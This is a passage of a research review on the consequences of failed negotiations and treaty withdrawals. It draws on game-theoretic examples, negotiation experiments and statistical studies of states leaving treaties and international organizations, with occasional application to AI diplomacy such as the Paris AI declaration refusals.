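One of the states does not know what kind of partner it faces. A "reciprocator" cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever, which game theorists call the grim strategy. A "defector" always defects. The state's payoffs, added up over all periods, are:

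| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, and stop if the partner defects | 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 | 0 + 0.6 × 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.5 |
| Defect from the start | 5 + 0.6 × 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 6.5 | 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 |

Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the partner is a reciprocator and 1 less if it is a defector. If p is the probability that the partner is a reciprocator, cooperation pays when

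7.5p + 1.5(1 − p) ≥ 6.5p + 2.5(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 0.5.

Suppose the state begins with a belief of 0.6, so it is willing to cooperate. The two then try to negotiate an agreement and fail. If such talks fail with probability 0.3 when the partner is a reciprocator and 0.6 when it is a defector, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

P(reciprocator | failure) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

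This is below 0.5, so cooperation stops. Suppose instead that the subject is so difficult that talks fail half the time even with a reciprocator. A failure then lowers the belief only to 0.30 / 0.54, or about 0.56, and cooperation continues. If talks are equally likely to fail with either kind of partner, the belief stays at 0.6. A failure therefore does harm to the extent that it reveals something new about the partner's intentions.

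The starting belief also matters. A state that is 90% sure of its partner would still be 82% sure after a failure of the more revealing kind, and its belief would fall below 50% only after four such failures in a row. Close allies can therefore keep cooperating after several failures of a kind that would end cooperation between wary rivals.

Stopping can also be a mistake. At a belief of 0.43, the partner would have reciprocated in 43 cases out of 100, and in those cases both sides lose cooperation that would have lasted. Successful talks would have raised the belief to about 0.72, so the damage looks greater when failure is compared with success than when it is compared with never having negotiated.

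The grim strategy keeps the arithmetic simple but is harsher than real diplomacy. If the partner only copied the state's last move, the state could earn 7.8 by alternating between defection and cooperation, more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation. Real governments usually resume cooperation, so the permanent break in the example overstates how long the harm would last.

### Direct experience

In this example, all states that start with the same belief and see the same failure should draw the same conclusion. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations*, a working paper on treaty withdrawal, that governments react differently even when they can all see the same withdrawal. The treaty's remaining members react much more strongly than outsiders do, which Schmidt attributes to direct experience. The members had accepted shared obligations, and the departing state renounced those obligations instead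 of trying to change them from within. The members then have to defend the treaty in public, which draws them further into the quarrel.

When the United States left the 2015 Paris climate agreement, the chair of the Least Developed Countries group called the withdrawal a "betrayal", although it followed the treaty's rules. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the other parties expressed disappointment and Iran's president said mutual trust was gone. Japan, which was not a party, worried mainly about whether the deal could continue. Malcolm Turnbull, Australia's prime minister, regretted the decision but added that Donald Trump had long promised it.

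Material losses add to the resentment. Leaving a security or trade treaty directly harms the remaining members, because the departing state may gain an advantage over those that still follow the rules. Leaving an environmental treaty harms members and outsiders alike, while leaving a human rights treaty does other states little material harm. Schmidt therefore expects members to cooperate less with a state after any withdrawal, especially a prominent one, but expects the damage to spread to other subjects mainly after withdrawals from security and economic treaties. His statistics on treaty ratifications broadly support these predictions.

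France's departure in 1966 from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces is the hardest of Schmidt's cases for Guzman's theory to explain. The other members knew that France intended to leave, so under a purely informational theory the exit itself should have done little damage. Schmidt finds that they still reacted angrily and sought to punish France. Their reaction looks like resentment, or like the coercion that Downs and Jones distinguish from lost reputation.

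The contrast between members and outsiders is less decisive. Guzman leaves open whether a country's reputation might differ from one country to another. If it does, members could reasonably lower their opinion of a departing state more than outsiders do. Members also have the most reason to study why it left.

Schmidt's theory covers one state leaving a treaty that others remain bound by, so it applies to the Paris AI declaration only by analogy. If partners get angry because a state gives up its membership, a refusal to sign should anger them less than an exit, even if the refusal gets as much publicity.

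### Interests that had already diverged

According to Schmidt's summary of the byproduct account, cooperation results from power and domestic politics, so a withdrawal only reflects an earlier change in them. The account comes partly from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), which is about why states keep treaties rather than what happens when treaties fail.

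States comply with most treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. Downs and colleagues suggest this may be because governments choose treaties that require only "modest departures" from what they would have done anyway. They call the size of that departure the depth of cooperation. Other scholars had concluded from the high compliance that enforcement was unimportant. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that an orchestra makes few mistakes after losing three-quarters of its rehearsals, though the orchestra may have switched to easier music. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them.

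Schmidt extends the byproduct account to failure, reasoning that if a treaty hardly changed anyone's behaviour, its loss should hardly change anything either. This does not work for every treaty. Downs and colleagues also describe deep agreements, such as world trade rules and European integration, whose members strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments. In their model of a tariff treaty between two states, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A state freed from a deep treaty has strong reasons to behave differently, so the byproduct account is most convincing for shallow texts, such as most AI summit declarations.

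In the worked example, this would mean that the belief fell below 0.5 before the talks began, perhaps because an election had brought a hostile government to power in the other state. Schmidt therefore treats a decline that begins before a state announces its exit as a sign of the byproduct account. But an early decline is also consistent with reputational theory, because governments that see an exit coming will lower their expectations in advance and learn nothing new from the announcement.

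### Promises that a government cannot deliver

A government may sincerely want an agreement and still fail to get it approved at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiation as a game at two tables. Governments bargain with each other at one table, and at the other each needs the consent of its own constituents, who may include legislators, agencies, interest groups or the general public. A government's "win-set" is the set of agreements its constituents would accept. Governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap, so the smaller the sets, the more likely the talks are to fail.

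Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could have kept, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot secure the approval it needs. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress would not ratify the change. Such a failure is weak evidence about the negotiators' intentions. If legislators would have blocked the deal whatever the government wanted, failure was equally likely whether the government was a reciprocator or a defector, so it should not change the belief in the worked example.

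But partners also care whether a government can carry out its promises. Putnam writes that between 1985 and 1987, German officials feared the Reagan administration would be politically unable to deliver any promise to cut its budget deficit, however sincere the president was. This fear was a key obstacle to economic coordination. A failed ratification can therefore harm later cooperation by revealing a government's political weakness at home, even if it reveals nothing about its intentions. Partners will probably doubt that the government can deliver any agreement that needs the same approval until the domestic majority changes.

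The Bonn economic summit of 1978 turned out better. American officials worked hard to convince their partners that Jimmy Carter could deliver the energy measures he was offering. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter kept his promise to act on oil prices.

Outsiders often cannot tell the two kinds of defection apart, and leaders have reasons to blur the difference. A president who blames the legislature for a broken promise may protect some of his own reputation. A small win-set also helps during negotiations, because a government that could not get a compromise approved at home can demand larger concessions abroad.

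Elections complicate the inference further. *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith, 2025) models national pledges under the Paris climate agreement, which the governing party makes before an election and the winner carries out or neglects. In the model, a governing party opposed to costly climate policy may have a reason to make an ambitious pledge. If missing the target would bring enough international criticism, its greener rival would try to meet it, and the expected cost would drive voters away from the rival. The party that made the pledge can then win and ignore it. In such a case, the missed target is better evidence of one party's electoral tactics than of whether the country will keep its commitments under another government.

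None of this explains the Paris AI refusals very well. The declaration needed no ratification, and both governments stated their own objections to the text, so their partners had no reason to think that either had wanted to sign but could not.

### Failure as a route to a better agreement

In the two-state example, a failure either harms later cooperation or makes no difference. A failure can also help, through bargaining over terms, the involvement of many parties, and lessons about design, which the example leaves out.

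In the example a state can only cooperate or defect, but real governments also negotiate the terms, and one that refuses a text may accept a different one. Helfer shows that even withdrawal can be a bargaining move. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, taking its funding with it, and returned after each had addressed its complaints. The United States and the European Communities also used withdrawal when the World Trade Organization was created. They left the old trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new one as a single package. Cooperation became deeper, but because these powers could leave, developing countries had to accept broader obligations that favoured American and European interests.

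Withholding cooperation from one partner is also harder when an agreement has many parties. A state that stops cutting pollution because one member cheated hurts every other member too. But states that want an agreement can negotiate elsewhere without the reluctant ones. Downs and colleagues suggest that excluding states likely to defect may allow the rest to set higher standards and enforce them, though they leave open whether governments must choose between a deep agreement and a broad one.

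Forum shifting of this kind does not always serve the original purpose. Iceland left the international whaling convention in 1992 and, with other countries that favoured whaling, set up the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission. The whaling states cooperated more, but through a rival body with competing norms. Iceland rejoined the convention in 2002, so moving to a new forum did not permanently keep it out of the old one.

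A failure can also rule out a bad design. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals* argues that sincere but failed attempts to cut emissions can be very informative, and warns that analysts may mistake them for deliberate non-compliance. It also favours small groups of motivated governments and firms that review each other's policies closely, because procedures that need everyone's consent usually produce the least that all will accept. Similarly, when a single veto blocks a treaty, its supporters learn a good deal about the consensus rule and little about each other's intentions, so they could reasonably try again under majority voting.

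### What each account predicts

The accounts differ on who reacts to a failure, which subjects the reaction affects and how long it lasts. Few of the works explicitly give a duration, so most of the predictions about it are inferences from each theory's logic.

| Account | Who changes behaviour | On which subjects | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reputation | All states that the failure surprised | All | Until new conduct changes their beliefs |
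| Separate reputations | States that think the defector values them no more than those it let down | Those with similar costs and equal or lower value | Until new conduct, or a sharply different government |
| Direct experience | Remaining members of the treaty | The treaty's own subject; others too if the exit was costly to members | Until relations recover |
| Byproduct | None because of the failure itself | Wherever interests have diverged | From before the failure until interests realign |
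| Domestic veto | States whose agreements need the same approval | Those that the same domestic groups can block | Until the domestic majority changes |
| Reform or forum shifting | States that still want an agreement | The subject of the failed agreement | Until they reach new terms or find a new forum |

More than one explanation can apply to the same failure. When a state leaves a treaty because its interests have changed, the remaining members may resent it, while outsiders may ignore its departure. A year later, some of the remaining members may agree on a stricter treaty without it.

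## Experiments on failed negotiations and broken promises

Resentment is hard to observe in governments, but researchers can produce it in a laboratory. They have people bargain or play games for money, give some of them a bad experience, and record what the participants do next. When researchers assign the bad experience at random, earlier ill will between the partners cannot explain the results, as it often can with real agreements.

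### After an impasse

In *Distributive spirals* (2001), O'Connor and Arnold compared negotiators who had reached a deal with negotiators who had not. Across three studies, those without a deal felt worse and thought less of their counterpart and of the process. They were less willing to work together again, and they planned to share less information and cooperate less. They also lost faith in negotiation as a way of managing conflict, which could affect their dealings with other people too. People who were confident in their ability to handle disputes did not show some of these effects.

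If people act on such plans, one failure makes the next more likely, which is the "spiral" in the title. But these were intentions, and people who have just failed may behave better than they expect to. *Negotiation Impasses*, a 2022 research review by Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, cites this work and a 2005 paper by O'Connor, Arnold and Burris for the claim that an impasse can damage relationships, reputations and later chances to create value.

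Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the harm from failed negotiations. *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) criticizes O'Connor and Arnold for using extremely tight bargaining zones. A bargaining zone is the range of deals that both sides would prefer to no deal. If a seller will accept $200 and a buyer will pay $230, the zone is $30 wide. When the zone is very narrow, even well-meaning people will often fail to find a deal, so failure is weak evidence about the other side's intentions. But negotiators usually don't know each other's limits, and people tend to explain others' behaviour by their character more than by their circumstances. Some of the bad opinions that follow an impasse may therefore be mistaken, and might soften if both sides learned how little room they had.

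The anger may also come from the bargaining itself. In their own experiment, Mertes and colleagues had participants negotiate with someone who secretly worked for the researchers and followed a set pattern of concessions. When this person conceded little, participants became angrier, doubted that the other side wanted a deal, and reached an impasse more often. A negotiator who has faced such tactics might resent them even after reaching an agreement.

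Most laboratory tasks also encourage people to agree. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 uses of words suggesting agreement and 232 of words suggesting an impasse. People in such exercises will probably see an impasse as a personal failure, whereas real negotiators sometimes want one. When Schweinsberg and colleagues surveyed people about their latest negotiation to end without agreement, 17% said both sides had wanted that outcome, 39% said one side had, and 44% said neither had. The United States and Britain chose not to sign in Paris, so there is little reason to expect them to feel the disappointment of people who tried to agree and could not. The governments that had hoped for their signatures are more like the participants in these studies.

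### Unequal shared histories

A failed agreement can leave one side worse off than the other, for example when a state makes concessions and its partner then withdraws. *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on how such a history affects the next negotiation, with 392 participants at a university in Budapest.

Both members of each pair answered trivia questions for money, and the researchers pooled their earnings. Some pairs split the pool equally. In the others, the member with more correct answers took everything, although the researchers had chosen questions that made winning largely a matter of luck. Nobody bargained at this stage, so the losers had experienced an unfair division rather than a failed negotiation. The participants then took a second quiz and had two rounds to agree on how to divide the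 new earnings. If their combined demands still exceeded the pool, it shrank by 20% and the rest was divided at random.

Among the 99 pairs with an unequal history, 27.7% reached an impasse, compared with 7.7% of the 39 pairs that had split the first pool equally. In another 58 pairs, a loser negotiated with a winner who had gained at somebody else's expense. Only 8.6% of these pairs failed to agree, so the impasses came from the history the two people shared and not simply from having lost. When the original partners' opening demands clashed, the losers' final demands averaged 55% of the pool and the winners' averaged 47%. Of the losers, 41% refused to lower their opening demand, compared with only 14% of the winners.

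The comparison groups were small, and the percentages correspond to three impasses among the pairs with an equal history and five among the rematched pairs. A larger follow-up, Dezső and Loewenstein's *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations* (2019), used 514 players and a cleaner design. Everyone earned money for a simple task, and coin flips decided who kept it. In some pairs, a single coin made one player a winner and the other a loser. In others, each player had a separate coin, so one could lose without the other gaining from it. Later, 22% of the 91 single-coin pairs reached an impasse, compared with 7% of the 75 pairs in which separate coins had produced a winner and a loser. This is a useful replication, though it shares two authors and a participant pool with the original.

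Dezső and Loewenstein also asked players what division would be fair. In the single-coin pairs, winners thought each player should get what they had earned in the second task. Losers thought they deserved 35% more than they had earned, and neutral spectators would have given them 54% more than they had earned. The impasses therefore seem to result more from the winners' refusal to take the past into account than from exaggerated claims by the losers.

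These results are hard to explain with a purely informational theory of reputation. Impasses became about three times as common, even though a coin flip gives no information about a partner's reliability and so should not change anyone's belief about whether the partner will cooperate. The results fit better with Schmidt's theory of direct experience, in which the members of a treaty react more strongly to a withdrawal than outsiders do. They suggest that a failure with one-sided losses will mostly damage relations between the states that gained and the states that lost.

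The governments that signed in Paris lost nothing obvious when others refused, so this kind of grievance should be weak there. It would be much stronger if a state paused a major AI programme under an agreement and its rival then left and pulled ahead. The rival would probably want to start new negotiations, but the state that had paused would want compensation first.

A successful agreement can also make later negotiations harder. Dezső and Loewenstein describe a 1993 experiment by Camerer and Loewenstein in which every pair of buyers and sellers agreed on a price. The researchers then revealed the worst price each side would have accepted and had the pairs negotiate again. Many pairs now failed to agree, particularly those whose first deal had been lopsided. Researchers who measure the damage from failure by comparing it with success therefore can't always assume that success is harmless.

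### Broken promises, with and without deception

People who fail to reach an agreement have not broken a promise. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated the effect of being treated badly by a partner from the effect of being lied to about it. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, believed they were playing several rounds with one real partner. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing it tripled the money to $18, and the partner chose how much to return.

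The partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Before the first two rounds, half the participants received notes falsely promising them $12. Before the third round, some participants received a promise of $9 in every remaining round, some an apology, some both and some neither. The researchers measured trust by how often participants passed the money.

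The table shows the effects in percentage points, which the researchers estimated by fitting a model to the choices. The last column is the sum of two of their estimates.

| Round | Effect of earlier deception, with no later message | Effect of a new promise after bad conduct alone | Effect of a new promise after deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 |
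| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 |
| Long-run projection | −37 | 0 | +8 |

Immediately after the bad conduct, participants who had been lied to trusted their partner as often as those who had not. Once the partner began to behave well, trust recovered faster among participants who had not been lied to. A researcher who measured trust only right after the second round would have missed the harm done by the deception.

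When a partner had behaved badly without lying, a new promise restored trust quickly, though by the sixth round good conduct alone had restored nearly as much. After deception, the same promise hardly helped at first. An apology without compensation made no clear difference in either case. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment in which apologies and offers of penance did restore cooperation.

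Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust "never fully recovers" after deception, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They observed four rounds of choices between the new messages and the announcement of the last round, and projected the long-run figures from those. The gap in round 6 is large, but nobody knows whether twenty more rounds of good conduct would have closed it.

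Participants' stated trust at the end also differed from their behavior. Among those whose partner had not lied, participants who received a promise rated their trust in the partner at 4.77 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.48 for those who received no message. By then the two groups were passing the money about equally often. People can evidently rely on a partner they still have doubts about, and governments probably can too.

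The best way to repair trust may depend on why an agreement failed. In another experiment Schweitzer and colleagues describe, participants watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. An apology earned more trust than a denial when she was accused of incompetence, but a denial earned more when she was accused of dishonesty. A government whose legislature has blocked an agreement is closer to the incompetence case, so it may do better to admit the problem and explain how it will secure approval next time. This is at best a hint, because the participants were judging a hypothetical candidate who had done them no harm.

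Games for two players also leave out the difficulty of reaching a target as a group. Suppose, as an invented example, that five governments each pledge 20 towards a shared testing centre that costs 100. One pays nothing, and the other four have spent 80 on a centre that cannot open. Before the failure, each government thought every other member was 90% likely to pay, so the chance that all four others would pay was 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the four that paid now think the defaulter is only 50% likely to pay next time, that chance falls to 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36%. A government might reasonably keep its money even though it still trusts three of its four partners. Continuing without the defaulter would raise each remaining member's share to 25, but the chance that the other three would all pay would be about 73%, which could save the project.

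### From students to governments

A student who feels cheated loses little money by being stubborn. In the 2019 experiment, an impasse destroyed about 420 forints (roughly €1.30) of an average pair's joint earnings. Governments that refuse to deal with each other may lose access to chips, markets or military help. This difference in stakes is a good reason to expect weaker effects among states, and some of the Paris signatories did later join the American-led Pax Silica.

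Governments also replace their negotiators, which should weaken any effect that depends on personal anger. When Dezső and colleagues gave losers a new partner, the impasse rate fell almost to that of pairs with an equal history. But a new diplomat still represents the state that gained or lost, and so is only partly a new partner. No participant in these experiments inherited a predecessor's grievance, so the experiments cannot show how far a change of staff or government would help. Such a change will probably do more to ease hurt feelings after an impasse than to resolve a claim to compensation.

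Domestic audiences probably have the opposite effect. A student in an experiment can quietly lower a demand, but a leader who has told voters that another country cheated them will find it harder to back down. Public anger can also continue after the officials who negotiated have left office. Leaders sometimes gain at home from walking away, so they may want an impasse and not be disappointed by it, but their partners may still resent it.

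Because states are in permanent contact, they have years to repair a relationship, unlike participants in a single-session experiment. That time should help most after bad conduct that involved no deception, since steady good behaviour was enough to restore trust in the trust game. Permanent contact also creates more occasions for old grievances to come up.

Good behaviour does more to restore trust when the other side can see it. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their design made trust easier to recover, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their money. A government that stops cooperating often loses that kind of information, so it may continue to distrust a partner that has changed. This is a particular risk in AI, where much of the relevant conduct takes place inside companies and military programmes.

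The difference between bad conduct and deception is the finding most likely to hold for governments, because officials also have reason to doubt a state that has lied to them. The open refusals in Paris deceived nobody, but a false report sent through the planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be more dangerous because the recipient might not believe later messages.

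## Statistical studies of states that leave treaties and organizations

Treaty withdrawals are easier to count than lies between governments, because a state that leaves a treaty normally gives written notice. The UN Charter has required states to register their treaties since 1945, and the public register also records which states joined and left each one. Researchers can therefore check whether other governments treated a state differently after it withdrew.

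### How Schmidt measured the damage

Schmidt expects a treaty's remaining members to react more strongly to an exit than outsiders do. He tested this on 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, which states ratified 74,255 times and left 1,430 times. Many departures were uncontroversial. The members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991, for example, and Greece left several economic agreements when it joined the European Economic Community, which already belonged to them. Schmidt excluded such cases and kept 572 "unilateral exits", in which one state leaves a treaty that still binds the others. His main analysis uses only the 222 that were the first exit from their treaty, because governments may expect further exits after the first.

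He measured cooperation by counting how many of the leaving state's existing treaties another state ratified each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada's score towards the United States that year is four. If Canada became wary of the United States, the score should fall. The measure is rather indirect, because a treaty may have dozens of members and it is not obvious why a government would stay out of one to avoid a single state.

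Schmidt then used difference-in-differences to compare fellow members of the abandoned treaty with outsiders. In his hypothetical example, the average number of treaties falls by 1 for members and by 0.5 for outsiders after the exit, so the estimated effect of the exit is a loss of 0.5 treaties per member.

Schmidt matched each member with up to five outsiders that had similar records over the previous four years, including how many treaties they shared with the leaving state and how much they traded with it. Outsiders with few ties to that state would make a poor comparison group.

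### A small loss that lasts

In the seven years after an exit, fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties alongside the leaving state than the matched outsiders did. The gap was 5.3% after one year and 9.8% after four. Because the difference-in-differences estimate measures only the gap between the two groups, Schmidt also examined the outsiders separately and found that their ratifications did not fall. Schmidt's summary of the published article gives a loss of 7 to 8% and again reports no significant effect on outsiders.

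The loss is modest. An average treaty has about 25 members, which together would have deposited 368 ratifications over seven years at their earlier rate. Schmidt's estimate implies 339, which is 29 fewer, or a little over one per member. A diplomat might not notice a drop that small in any single relationship.

Leaving states also joined fewer treaties after their exit, but the drop was about the same with members and outsiders, so it does not explain the gap. The data also do not fit the byproduct account well. Under that account, cooperation should fall before the exit, but Schmidt found no such decline when he moved each exit two years earlier in his data.

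This is probably the best statistical evidence against the byproduct account, but the account could still be true for two reasons. Ratification is slow, so governments may have stopped negotiating with a difficult partner while still ratifying treaties they had agreed years before. An election could also bring in a leader who leaves a treaty and quarrels with its members over other things in the same year. The members would then start to pull away when the state left, even if leaving itself did no harm.

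The damage seems to outlast the leaders who cause it. Members' ratifications were still below their earlier level ten years after the exit, and Schmidt found that the effect was about the same whether or not the leaving state had changed its leader. France is an exception. Its NATO allies ratified fewer treaties alongside it from 1966 until 1970, when Charles de Gaulle, the president who had ordered the withdrawal, died. By 1972 their ratifications were back at the earlier level. Schmidt thinks this recovery may be unusual. If he is right, a later American government might face more distrust because of its predecessor's treaty exits than theories about leaders' individual reputations suggest.

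### Which exits do more damage

Leaving a treaty reduced cooperation on similar subjects, whatever the treaty was about. The working paper says that only exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. Schmidt's summary of the published version says, more cautiously, that this spillover grows with the material cost of the exit.

Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, against 121 from economic ones, so the finding provides very little evidence about arms control. Some treaties also fall into more than one category. When Schmidt removed those that combined economic or security matters with human rights or the environment, the spillover became less pronounced. The direction of the effect is still consistent with Downs and Jones, who expected broken trade and security agreements to do the widest damage.

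Exits did more harm when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the treaty was the founding charter of an international organization. The result for large treaties also helps rule out the possibility that outsiders were indifferent because they had not heard about the exit. If that were so, the gap between members and outsiders should be widest for small treaties that few outsiders follow, but Schmidt found the opposite.

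All these figures concern cooperation with the state that left. Other states may achieve more without it. While France was isolated in the late 1960s, the United States pushed through the Kennedy Round of trade talks and concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union and others. France did not join that treaty until 1992.

In a later paper, *Treaty Withdrawal and the Development of International Law*, Schmidt studied how treaties change after a state leaves. The remaining members have a reason to reform the treaty to keep it working, but their damaged relations with the state that left make it harder to negotiate with it elsewhere. Using UN records again, he found more reforms to the treaties that states had left and fewer to similar treaties with comparable members. The decrease was larger than the increase, so looking only at the abandoned treaties would miss the overall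 decline in reforms.

### What leaving costs, and how often states return

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas study withdrawals from organizations, which they define as bodies with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They compiled their cases mainly from press reports, because no central register exists. They found 387 withdrawals since 1914, or only three or four a year, and see no recent increase.

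Some researchers regard withdrawal as a last resort in bargaining. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and stayed. Data on withdrawals therefore leave out many disputes that ended in a deal, and probably give too gloomy a picture of what happens when a state demands changes.

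A state that leaves an international organization mainly loses standing. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, report that it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council and that other states are less likely to sign treaties with it. Analysts and investors also view it less favorably. For economic organizations, which make up more than half of the total, the material losses were limited. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas partly attribute this to states choosing which organizations to leave and tending to stay where they would lose a lot by leaving. The modest losses are therefore a poor guide to what a state would lose from an exit that a prudent government would have avoided.

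The Security Council result appears to conflict with Schmidt. The whole UN General Assembly elects the temporary members, and most of its voters will not have belonged to a small or regional organization that a candidate left. If leaving such an organization loses a candidate votes, then states outside it do react. However, states that leave organizations are often outliers already and may lose elections for that reason alone.

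Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that about half of the states that withdraw eventually return, though they put the figure at 40% in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024). Return is common but can take decades, and quick and slow returns are counted equally. The United States rejoined the International Labour Organization in 1980, five years after giving notice, but it announced its withdrawal from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea in 1919 and came back only in 1971.

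In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, a longer list than any in the historical data. Only a few of them are among the roughly 90 formal organizations to which the country belongs. Most of the non-UN bodies on the list are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. The political science website Good Authority points out that commentators use the same phrase for many kinds of exit, and that the differences matter when comparing them. Some of the 66 withdrawals may never happen, since most institutions have waiting periods during which a government can reverse its decision.

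### When organizations die

International organizations rarely collapse because a member withdraws. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organizations between 1909 and 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organization as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, unless another body had replaced or absorbed it. Only 13% of withdrawals were from organizations that eventually died, and only 7% of the organizations that died had previously had a member withdraw.

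They then estimated whether a member's exit in one year changed the organization's risk of death in the next, allowing for its size, region and purpose and for the world wars. The exit of an average member made no clear difference.

The evidence about several members leaving together is less settled. In an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas concluded that an organization is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves. The published estimates still show a slight increase in risk but are too uncertain to support that conclusion. The League of Nations shrank from 58 members to 23 before it dissolved in 1946. But the Central European Free Trade Agreement lost four members, 63% of the total, when they joined the European Union in 2004, and continued after recruiting new ones.

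Exits by founding members did raise an organization's risk of dying, which was about 5.3 times as high in the year after a founder announced it was leaving (the published coefficient is 1.664, and e^1.664 ≈ 5.3). The margin of error runs from about 1.4 times to almost 20. Since under 1% of organizations die in a typical year and the data contain only 74 founder withdrawals, the estimate probably rests on two or three deaths.

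Founders may also leave because an organization is already failing. The International Tin Council existed to keep tin prices up. New technology reduced demand for tin in the early 1980s, and the council's treaty expired in 1982. The United States and Brazil, both founders, did not sign the replacement. Producers outside the council kept adding to supply, and the council could not stop prices from collapsing in 1985. It ended in 1990. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that in such cases withdrawal can be a symptom of an organization's failure.

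### Does a powerful state's exit weaken what remains?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found, however, that organizations that lost an economically powerful member were more likely to survive. They suggest that the remaining members may unite or reform the organization, or that the powerful state may return.

The statistical evidence that a powerful state's exit protects an organization is weak. The estimated coefficient is about −37, which, taken literally, means that the organization's risk of death almost disappears after the exit. An estimate that extreme usually arises when no organization in the data died in the year after such an exit. But at a yearly death rate of 0.7%, we would expect fewer than one death after the 100 recorded exits by powerful states even if those exits had no effect. The absence of deaths shows that these exits don't usually kill an organization within a year, but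 it is little evidence that they protect organizations.

In the longer record, 51 organizations lost an economically powerful member. Of these, 44 survived and five eventually died, compared with deaths among about a quarter of all organizations in the data. Some of this difference would appear even if exits had no effect, because an organization that lasts a century has more time to lose a powerful member than one that collapses after ten years.

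Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that organizations were less likely to cease to exist after a member left and later returned, and somewhat more likely to do so after a member left permanently. The comparison is partly circular, since a state can return only to an organization that still exists.

Survival is also a low standard, because an organization can keep its secretariat and hold its meetings while accomplishing much less than before. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) applied a stricter test to 115 American withdrawals from organizations and agreements between 1945 and 2020. He compared the ten years before and after each withdrawal where the records allowed. He classified an institution as decaying if participation, commitment to its rules and budget, or regular meetings declined, and as resilient if all three held steady or improved.

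About two-thirds of the institutions were resilient, including 80% of the organizations but only 55% of the agreements. A powerful state's exit therefore seldom destroys an institution, but decline is fairly common. UNESCO still exists, for example, but Heinkelmann-Wild says it suffered a severe financial crisis after the American withdrawal. Because he did not include institutions that the United States stayed in, his figures don't show how many would have declined anyway. They also don't show that exits strengthen institutions, because he counts an institution that stayed the same as resilient.

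His study is more useful for explaining which institutions are resilient. Those with precise rules, a sizeable secretariat, and powers to monitor members and settle disputes did best. Each additional powerful member that remained raised the probability of resilience by about 2.5 percentage points. The probability was about 29 points lower when cooperation was of little use without the United States or when the US government tried to undermine the institution. It was about 28 points higher for human rights institutions.

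In a later article, Heinkelmann-Wild (2025) examines 41 attempts by the first Trump administration to challenge 24 institutions and finds that most held up well. He expects the institutions to survive further attacks if their officials and powerful members can balance appeasing Trump with leading in his place.

Whether one state's exit appears to lead to others can depend on the period studied, as the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) shows. The United States, which provided a quarter of UNIDO's budget, announced its departure in 1995. UNIDO cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, while Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. In their 2024 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use it as an example of members banding together. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including Denmark, followed within five years. A study of only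 the ten years after the American exit would have missed these later departures.

### Does one exit lead to others?

UNIDO's later troubles look like contagion, where one state's exit makes others more likely. Schmidt describes exits as contagious, citing a 2019 article by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, so he excluded later exits from his main analysis. When he included them, the estimated damage was smaller. However, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write in their 2026 brief that one state's exit does not usually prompt others.

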